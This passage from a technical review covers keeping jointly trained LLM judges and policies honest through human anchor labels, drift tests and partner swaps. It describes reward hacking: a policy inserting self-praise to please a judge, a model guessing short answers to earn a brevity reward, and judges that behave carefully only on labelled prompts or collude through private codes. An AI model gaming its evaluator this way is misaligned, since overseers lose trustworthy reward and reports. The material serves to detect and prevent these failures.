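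Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. But their method doesn't train the evaluator's verdicts directly, so the labels probably work mainly by giving the policy an accurate reward on the prompts with known answers. Empty assurances could raise the policy's reward on any problem, so penalising them on a few problems discouraged them on all.

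The form of the reward may have helped too. Suppose an empty assurance raises the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.99 on an unlabelled problem, which raises the reward by 0.04. On a labelled problem, an evaluator that detects the wrong answer might give "yes" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99, which lowers the reward by 4.6. If 1% of problems are labelled, that one loss outweighs the combined gains on the other 99. Standard GRPO would remove most of this difference in size because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, but Rentschler and Roberts left that step out. The 1% figure may therefore not carry over to pipelines that include it. Their problems were also all of one kind, so the labelled ones represented the rest well.

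*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) uses a similar method for a critic that advises agents. It gives the critic the official score for each attempt and tells the critic to base its advice strictly on that score.

A short run may need no human labels. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trained a policy to propose machine-learning ideas, using only a frozen critic's verdicts as the reward, and got a useful signal in runs of about 40 steps. The collapse on GSM8K came late, so success in a short run is weak evidence that a long one would succeed.

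### How much real data keeps self-training stable

An older theory gives a more exact answer for a simpler case. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data and their own output. Let $\nu$ be the number of synthetic examples for each real one. They proved that a model starting close enough to the best solution returns to it if

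$$\nu\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real data and the closest distribution the model can produce. The constant $\alpha$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best solution, and $L$ limits how much that sharpness varies between examples. The paper's conclusion gives 1 instead of 1/2, but the proof requires 1/2. If the model can match the data perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and more than two-thirds of the mixture must be real, while a less capable model needs a larger share of real data.

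This condition guarantees stability, but training can also be stable without it. Suppose a model only estimates an average. After each round, its estimate is the average of the mixture, so the error is multiplied by $\nu/(1+\nu)$. With 1% real data, $\nu = 99$ and the error halves about every 69 rounds. Without sampling noise, any amount of real data eventually corrects the estimate, but a smaller amount takes longer.

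In the experiments, every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse. One image generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. On face photographs, the same type of generator needed at least about two real images per synthetic one to stay stable. Every round reused the same real images, so stability did not depend on new ones.

Later work relaxed the requirement. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that errors can stay bounded if each round's output is added to all the earlier data instead of replacing it, even though the share of real data keeps shrinking. The same year, Damien Ferbach, Quentin Bertrand and colleagues studied models that retrain on outputs chosen by people or a reward model. They found that this selection drives the model towards the preferred outputs, and that including a fixed share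 of real data keeps the process stable.

That last case is closest to joint training. The 2023 theorem covers a model that copies its own mistakes, with no reward favouring particular ones. When a policy learns to exploit its judge, the reward does favour particular mistakes, so the two-thirds figure is not a target for evaluator pipelines.

### Experts who mark the proofs and the marking

Shao and colleagues used human labels at two levels in DeepSeekMath-V2. The procedure was as follows:

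1. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for a fatal flaw.
2. A verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and give it a score $s'$. If the expert's score was $s$, the verifier earned $1 - |s' - s|$.
3. Mathematicians scored the verifier's analyses on whether the errors they cited were real and justified the score.
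4. A meta-verifier learned to predict those expert scores.
5. The verifier trained again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. A correct grade supported by invented errors now earned little.
6. The verifier's score became the reward for a model that writes proofs, and the new proofs supplied training data for the next verifier.

After step 5, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses on a validation set rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. The analyses may have become more faithful, or only better suited to the meta-verifier. Expert scores for the same analyses would help show which happened.

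In the last two rounds, an automated process also entirely replaced human labelling of the new proofs. The verifier writes many analyses of each proof, and the meta-verifier checks each reported error several times. An analysis is accepted if most of these checks confirm its findings. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are accepted, the proof gets that score. If the checks confirm no errors, the proof gets a 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

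Repeated checking works well for errors that the verifier sometimes catches. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching an error, at least one of 32 independent analyses will catch it 97% of the time. If the verifier never catches the error, more analyses don't help. The flawed proof gets a score of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept others like it. Shao and colleagues say the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

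The best outside evidence comes from mathematicians who graded the final model's proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 of the verifier's checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real gaps. These results suggest that the verifier is reliable when its checks are unanimous, although they cover only a few dozen problems. They don't directly test the rise to 0.96, which concerns the errors the verifier cites. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on 91 other problems is less independent, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

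*EnGRICH* (2026) replaces the trained meta-verifier with a frozen one. It trains a reward model using human critiques, and the frozen verifier compares each new critique with a fixed list of up to five decisive points about the two answers. The reward model can't change this standard during training, even to correct a poor list.

### Early labels and labels from other tasks

Human labels may matter most at the start, when the components have no reliable standard to agree on. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that answers science questions and writes checks for the answers, such as whether a result is physically possible. A frozen 235-billion-parameter model applies each check to each answer.

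The first stage uses 4,000 questions with known answers. The reward for a correct answer is 1. The reward for a check is the share of wrong answers it rejects, but it becomes negative if the check also rejects a correct answer. The second stage uses up to 30,000 questions without labels. The reward for an answer is then the share of checks it passes, and the system treats an answer as correct if it passes at least about 80% of the checks.

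When agreement was the only reward in the second stage, the model wrote trivial checks, such as whether an answer had the right format. He and colleagues therefore also rewarded the model for writing checks that covered different aspects of a question and stayed on topic, which they measured with a frozen text-embedding model.

The complete method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 61.6% to 65.7%. Without the labelled stage and the extra reward, the score fell to 58.1%. With the labelled stage but not the extra reward, it reached 63.1%, so the early labels added about five points. That difference is only about ten of the test's 198 questions, and on the much larger MMLU-Pro test the two runs without the extra reward differed by only 0.3 points.

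The second stage also kept some outside reference, because a frozen judge applied the checks. When the policy applied them itself, its GPQA-Diamond score fell to 59.6%. The results therefore don't show that a model can train safely on its own judgments after a few early labels. In the two-judge model, early labels improve the starting point but stop correcting bias once training no longer uses them. With the earlier values, a bias of 0.4 doubles within 200 steps after the labels are removed.

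Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, continues to use labels but takes them from different tasks. The model first learns to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, it compares its own answers to open-ended prompts in pairs, using rubrics that include some written by people. It also answers prompts whose results a program can check, and those results continually update its critic. Moonshot expects the improved judgment to carry over to creative writing and other subjective work.

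This arrangement supplies plenty of easily obtained labels for the current policy's answers, but none for the open-ended tasks. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a related approach for tasks such as coding and search, in which learned judges add finer distinctions to a verified reward. The approach also uses several alternative rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit.

### Choosing which reward to trust

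Even when a reliable check is added to a judge's score, the judge's score can outweigh it when the two conflict. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. A judge scored each prediction on five criteria, and for some of the data a program also checked whether the prediction was right. The team combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of nine to one.

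The policy learned to insert self-praise, such as a statement that the operation had completed successfully, to raise the judge's score. The team counts the program check among its remedies. But if the ratio works as a pair of weights, the policy loses 2.5 of 25 points for failing the check and can recover them by raising the judge's score 0.56 on its five-point scale. The team also told the judge to grade predictable content by exact match, so praise there did not raise the score.

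In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that even two sensible rewards can conflict. They trained Qwen3-4B to give correct mathematical answers in fewer than 200 tokens. When they added the rewards for correctness and brevity together, the model guessed in about nine tokens. It solved 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 63% when trained for correctness alone. Training pushed the model towards brevity because it could earn that reward every time, whereas earning the correctness reward required solving the problem.

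Giving brevity a smaller weight may not help under GRPO. Suppose brevity is worth 0.1 and all four answers to a hard problem are wrong, but one is short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO's scaling gives the short answer an advantage of 1.7, the same as if brevity were worth 1. In another test, lower weights delayed a smaller model's collapse but did not prevent it.

To choose which reward to trust, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. They sample text from each copy and measure how much more likely that text is under the copy than under the starting model. They trust the reward that moves the model least by this measure. They reason that exploiting a reward often requires behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, such as answering every problem with the same short guess. This method selected correctness in all their tests.

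If $T$ is the trusted reward and $A$ is the other, both 0 or 1, the final reward is

$$R = T\,\frac{1 + A}{2}$$

A wrong answer scores 0 regardless of length, a long correct answer scores 0.5, and a short correct answer scores 1. Trained with this rule, the model solved 58% of problems within four attempts, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone.

The selection method could fail badly with learned judges. A judge that accepts everything would look the most trustworthy because identical rewards produce no update, so the model copy trained on it would barely change. A judge that shares the starting model's biases might also change its copy very little. Li and colleagues tested fixed rules rather than judges that were still being trained, and they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what people want. A developer should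 first check that a reward separates answers known to be good from answers known to be bad.

Reliable checks can also control changes to the evaluator. *SkillCoach* (2026) accepts a revised rubric only if the score from a fixed program check does not fall and the evidence behind the evaluation improves. It rejects revisions that only make the judge more confident.

### When the labels don't reach the problem

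Labels are easiest to get for arithmetic and code, so an anchor may cover only those tasks. Suppose training pushes a judge towards leniency on both arithmetic and essays with $\beta = 0.02$, but only arithmetic has labels, and 80% of each correction carries over to essays. The arithmetic error stops growing once the corrections cancel the push. Those corrections cancel only 80% of the push on essays, so the essay error keeps growing at a fifth of its original speed. After 10,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, it reaches about 4.3, compared with 20 without labels.

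Giving the arithmetic labels more weight doesn't stop this growth, because the arithmetic error shrinks and the total correction stays the same. A few essay labels do stop it. An essay anchor of 0.01, a fifth of the arithmetic anchor of 0.05, holds the essay error at 0.4. Kimi K2's method is therefore most convincing where judgment carries over almost completely between tasks. Where it doesn't, a few human labels on the open-ended tasks probably help more than many extra program-checked answers.

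A component may also learn which prompts have labels and behave well only on those. Suppose two judges are each 80% accurate, half of the answers are right, and 10% of prompts have labels. Each judge earns 1 point for agreeing with the other on an unlabelled prompt and 10 points for a correct verdict on a labelled one.

| What both judges do | Unlabelled prompts | Labelled prompts | Average reward |
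|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every answer carefully | 0.68 | 8 | 1.41 |
| Accept every answer | 1 | 5 | 1.40 |
| Judge carefully only on labelled prompts | 1 | 8 | 1.70 |

The labels are just valuable enough for careful judges to get more reward than judges that accept everything, but judges that recognise labelled prompts get more than either. Increasing the weight of the labels doesn't remove this advantage. Gold examples such as those in Soft-SVeRL could have the same weakness if they look different from the policy's own answers.

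Picking prompts for labelling at random from the ordinary training stream, after the policy has answered and the judge has given its verdict, keeps both from detecting which prompts will be labelled. Rentschler and Roberts partly did this by showing the correct answer only to the evaluator, so the policy could not tell which prompts had labels. Replacing labelled examples regularly keeps the judge from memorising them. Selection can't be random if labels come only from program checks, because programs can check a mathematics problem but not a poem, and the two kinds of prompt are easy to distinguish. This is another reason to have people label some open-ended prompts.

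**Wrong or outdated labels.** Random labelling mistakes do limited harm. If 10% of right-or-wrong labels are reversed at random, the average correction still points in the right direction and is 80% as strong. A consistent bias is worse because the labels pull the judge towards it, and giving them more weight strengthens that pull. Correct labels can also become outdated. An expert who approved the Chinese tutoring company's pitch in 2020 might have been right, but the ban a year later would have made that label misleading.

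A developer can have other experts relabel a random sample and stop using labels that depend on facts or rules that have changed. Relabelling only disputed cases costs less, and the automated process in DeepSeekMath-V2 can send disputed proofs to experts. But if the verifier and meta-verifier make the same error, there is no dispute, so experts would never see it. Part of the labelling budget should therefore go to cases on which all the components agree.

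## Checks that show whether jointly trained judges have moved

To tell whether correcting a judge during training has worked, a developer needs a held-out anchor, which is a set of answers with human labels that no component trains on. The judge scores these answers at intervals, and the developer compares its scores with the labels. The labels used for the correction can't show whether it worked, because the judge has learned from them.

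Average reward and agreement between judges, which are already tracked during training, are not enough to show whether the judges have moved. Average reward rises when a judge becomes more lenient as well as when the outputs improve, and two judges can keep agreeing while their shared error grows.

Agreement can become less trustworthy as training continues. *False Frontiers* (2026) audited a system in which one model writes questions with answers and another learns to solve them. Over 129 training steps, the two models increasingly agreed on wrong answers, whereas random mistakes in the answers would mostly have made them disagree.

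### Sample sizes and repeated checks

Suppose an anchor has 400 answers and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of them. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02$$

or 2 percentage points, so the judge's accuracy on similar answers is probably between 76% and 84%. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 answers.

Detecting a change in the judge is easier than measuring its accuracy, because the old and new versions can score the same answers. If both versions score the same 400 answers, and 6% of verdicts go from right to wrong while 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5 points. If each version scored a different set of 400 answers, the standard error would be about 2.8 points.

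An anchor should also contain similar numbers of right and wrong answers, even if wrong ones are rare in training. If the policy is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 400 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones, so an estimated false-positive rate of 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A judge that accepted every answer would still be about 95% accurate on that sample.

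Every check also brings another chance of a false alarm. If a judge hasn't changed, 20 independent checks at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A developer who plans exactly 20 checks can run each at the 0.25% level instead. But developers often extend training runs, and they check more often when something seems wrong, so they need a test that stays valid however often they check and whenever they stop.

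### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes such a test for companies that use a language model to score their product's output. When the average score falls, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its supplier updated the model without notice. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside 200 answers that people have rated from 0 to 1. The current judge rates them too.
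2. For each answer, the developer computes $g = (\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. The average, $g_0$, is the baseline.
3. During monitoring, the judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor answer for every five items in the ordinary stream.
4. Each new value of $g$ updates a running statistic that starts at 1. To test for leniency, the update multiplies it by $1 + \lambda(g - g_0)$. A second statistic, with the sign reversed, tests for strictness. The number $\lambda$ works like the size of a bet and depends only on earlier results.
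5. The method raises an alarm when any statistic reaches $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of qualities the judge rates and $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ averages $g_0$, so each multiplier averages 1 and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With five qualities and two directions there are ten bets, so a threshold of 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts.

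Small changes take much longer to detect. Suppose $g$ has a standard deviation of 0.15 and the judge's scores rise by 0.1, which raises $g$ by 0.05. The statistic then reaches 100 after roughly 90 anchor scores. With a rise half as large, it takes about 340, because the growth rate depends on the square of the change.

A similar test tracks the product's scores. If only that test raises an alarm, the product has probably got worse, since a worse product can't affect the anchor answers. If the anchor alarm comes first, or soon enough after the product alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge. It does this even if the product has also got worse, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable.

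Li simulated streams of 1,200 answers in which the judge changed after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, and another gave the original model a stricter prompt. The table gives results from 60 runs on a set of assistant answers, with the median delay in answers after the change:

| Test | False alarms without a change | Lenient model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
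|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 3% | 97%, after 498 | 97%, after 370 |
| A 5% test repeated at every new anchor score | 75% | 73%, after 130 | 73%, after 138 |
| Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector | 8% | 8%, after 555 | 65%, after 530 |

The repeated test is fast because it raises alarms easily, and in 16 of the 60 runs it raised one before the change. Li's main result for the lenient model is 60 detections in 60 runs, but the 97% in the comparison suggests that two of those alarms also came early. On a second dataset, which contains summaries, Li's test detected the lenient model in 83% of runs and the stricter prompt in 100%.

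The anchor test has to detect a change in the judge quickly, because a stricter judge also sets off the product alarm. With 50 anchor answers and one re-scored for every 20 ordinary answers, the method wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. It never made this mistake with 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five ordinary answers. If the judge already scores every ordinary answer, this faster schedule adds about a fifth more scoring.

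The method would need to change for joint training, for two reasons. First, developers want a judge in training to change, but Li's test can raise an alarm even when the judge improves. Second, errors can cancel out in the average gap. Suppose half of the anchor answers are right, and the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 80% for right answers and rises from 20% to 30% for wrong ones. The judge still accepts 55% of answers overall, so the average gap stays the same while $H$ falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

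A developer could instead bet on whether each verdict is wrong, and raise an alarm only if the error rate exceeds its starting value. Li tested sudden changes to a finished judge, so the reported delays may not apply to gradual drift.

### Choosing the anchor answers

*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking changes to a rubric can leave a judge's benchmark performance intact while reducing its accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%. Policies trained on labels from such a judge acquired the same bias.

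An anchor taken only from a benchmark could fail to show this at all, and so could a mixed anchor. If 40 of 400 answers are essays and accuracy on essays falls by 28 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2.8 points, even though the fall on essays alone is more than four times the standard error. The anchor should cover every kind of task the judge will score, with separate results for each.

But separate tests are less sensitive. Dividing the anchors in Li's example among six topics would raise the threshold from 100 to 600. Each topic would then need about 39% more anchor scores to reach the threshold, but would get only a sixth of them. Li pooled the topics for this reason. A developer who has enough anchor scores for only two groups could separate the tasks that have labels in training from those that don't, since drift is more likely where no labels correct it.

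When a rubric generator is also being trained, the judge should score the anchor with newly generated rubrics, because stored rubrics would hide any drift in the generator. Scoring the anchor again with the stored rubrics helps show which component changed. If accuracy falls only with the new rubrics, the generator is the likelier cause.

### Why people have to keep labelling

Even a well-chosen anchor covers only the answers in it. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz argues that this becomes a serious problem once systems adapt to their judges. Researchers typically validate a judge by comparing its scores with human judgments of existing search systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, for example to rank documents or filter training data. This often improves results by human standards too. But the new systems' output reflects the judge's preferences, so the earlier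 validation no longer shows whether the judge can evaluate these systems.

Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search algorithm. That algorithm would then get a perfect score. Developers can also build common safeguards, such as panels of judges and varied prompts, into the systems being evaluated. Dietz concludes that every evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgments of current systems, because developers can't build human judgment into a system in the same way.

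The paper bases its argument on earlier studies and has no new experiment, but Zhou's results support it. Training made the policy's wrong answers more convincing to a frozen judge. Because the judge was frozen, its verdicts on a fixed anchor would not have changed. Zhou could detect the problem with a hidden exact-match check, but most open-ended tasks require people to check the answers.

*EvoLM* also shows that a reward model's score on a fixed test can be a poor guide to how well it trains a policy. A reward model that scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2 produced the weakest policy in the comparison, with an average of 59.7%. EvoLM's own evaluator scored 46.0% on the same test, but its policy averaged 69.3%. The two evaluators differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap between the policies.

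### A weekly human review

Netflix kept collecting human labels during an experiment with short explanations of its recommendations. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge that decides which explanations members see. Each week, people rated about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newly added titles. The sample included explanations that the judge had accepted at once, accepted after revision or rejected.

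At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority verdict served as the correct label. The review measured how many bad explanations the judge rejected, how many good ones it accepted, and how often it rejected bad ones for the right reason. On each measure, the judge had to score at least

$$\text{mean of the raters' scores} - 2 \times \text{their standard deviation}$$

If the raters score 0.94, 0.90 and 0.86 against the majority, the judge needs 0.82. In a harder week with scores of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, it needs only 0.55. Adjusting the threshold this way avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find difficult, but careless raters would lower the threshold too.

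The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. If three raters and a judge are all 80% accurate with independent errors, each rater matches the majority 84% of the time and the judge only 74%. A judge can therefore be as accurate as the raters and still fall below the band.

In five weeks of testing with tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the band on every measure, so the procedure for re-tuning a drifting judge has never run in live use. Reading the samples also revealed problems that the scores missed, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. In such cases, experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

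Kong and colleagues used each week's labels as a check, then added them to the judge's tuning data. This makes good use of expensive labels, but the next independent check needs a new sample.

### Swapping partners between training runs

A held-out anchor can show that a rubric generator and judge have become less accurate, but not whether they rely on a private code. A test from research on cooperative games can help detect one. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share information through limited hints.

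Agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Each pair had developed its own meanings for the hints. In one mixed pair, an agent named a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues then relabelled the colours at random for each agent during training, which made such codes harder to establish. This change and an extra task, predicting which cards were playable, together raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 22.07. Scores with familiar partners stayed near 24 in every version, so the difference didn't show up in the ordinary training score.

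To apply the test to judges, a developer would train the whole system several times with different random seeds, then pair each rubric generator with the judges from the other runs and measure accuracy on held-out human labels. If the original pairs average 75% and the mixed pairs 62%, 13 points of accuracy depend on the generator and judge having been trained together.

Such a drop could come from useful specialisation, so the developer should also compare training reward. If the original pairs earn more reward than the mixed pairs but are no more accurate, that suggests collusion. A small drop doesn't rule out shared bias, because swapping partners will change little if every run starts from the same pretrained model and learns to favour longer answers.

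Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether different seeds provide enough variety in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. In another cooperative game, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This suggests that different seeds may be enough, although the study covered only one game and one training method. The team trained eight seeds per implementation because scores fell into several clusters that fewer seeds could miss.

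Nobody appears to have published a full partner swap for jointly trained rubric generators and judges. Xu and colleagues don't report one for their system. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) and *GenRubric* (2026) pair that system's rubric generator with outside judges, but they do this to compare rubric generators and don't measure how much performance the original pair loses when separated.

Other studies have changed one side at a time:

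- *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) built a set of rubrics with one judge, froze it and tried it with four others. Average accuracy across all five judges was 80.6%, compared with 57.4% without the rubrics.
- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge and changed the rubric writer. Accuracy was 79.2% with Gemini's own rubrics, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 77.5% with those of a small Qwen model, compared with 75.9% without rubrics.
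- *Autorubric* (2026) changed the judge that evaluated a trained policy. The policy's score rose by 0.039 according to the training judge and by 0.023 according to an outside judge. The second test also used newly written answers, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

These results suggest that good rubrics often work with unfamiliar judges. They provide little evidence about private codes, which are more likely when both sides learn together. In the closest test of joint behaviour, by Luo and colleagues, a trained agent paired with an untrained partner never accepted unverified work in the first three episodes.

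A developer can also separate partners during training. *False Frontiers* does this by dividing the source documents into two parts and using solvers trained on one part to score questions from the other. This makes it harder for the question writer and its scorer to learn the same mistake.

### When to pause, roll back or relabel

Fixed anchors and fresh labels detect different problems, so the right response depends on both:

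| Accuracy on fixed anchors | Accuracy on fresh answers | Likely cause | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The judge or rubric generator has drifted | Pause training and roll back | Lost training steps |
| Stays the same | Falls | The policy's new answers are harder to judge | Pause the policy, label its recent answers and update the judge | Human labels |
| Falls | Stays the same | The judge has specialised in current answers, or the anchor labels are outdated | Have people relabel a sample of the anchor | A smaller number of labels |

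These are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them together in joint training. Pausing training is the cheapest first response because it stops the policy from learning from a judge that may be unreliable while people investigate. But a pause leaves expensive computers idle, so false alarms waste money. Cutting the permitted false-alarm rate in Li's test from 10% to 1% raises the threshold from 100 to 1,000, and detecting real drift then takes about 50% more anchor scores.

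Rolling back requires saved copies of the policy and every evaluator component from the same training step. Restoring only the judge would leave a policy that has already learned to produce whatever the drifted judge overrated. The latest copy may already have drifted, since drift begins before the alarm. Re-scoring the anchor with each saved judge can identify the last accurate version, which takes computing time but no new labels.

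Using the anchor to choose among many copies of a judge makes the anchor less independent. If 20 judges are all 80% accurate and their sampling errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will appear almost 84% accurate on 400 answers. Testing it on a second anchor that wasn't used to choose it can correct this overestimate.

A weekly sample of fresh labels like Netflix's needs at least 900 ratings, or 30 hours of work at two minutes each. With 300 answers, the standard error for a judge with 80% accuracy is 2.3 percentage points, so a fall of 2 or 3 points in one week is weak evidence of drift. It may justify collecting more labels before rolling the judge back.

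Netflix manually reviews every re-tuned rubric and keeps the old one in case it needs to be restored. In a jointly trained system, restoring the old judge is only a temporary fix, because training with the same rewards and labels will move it again. Before resuming training, the developer has to add labels where the judge failed or change the reward.
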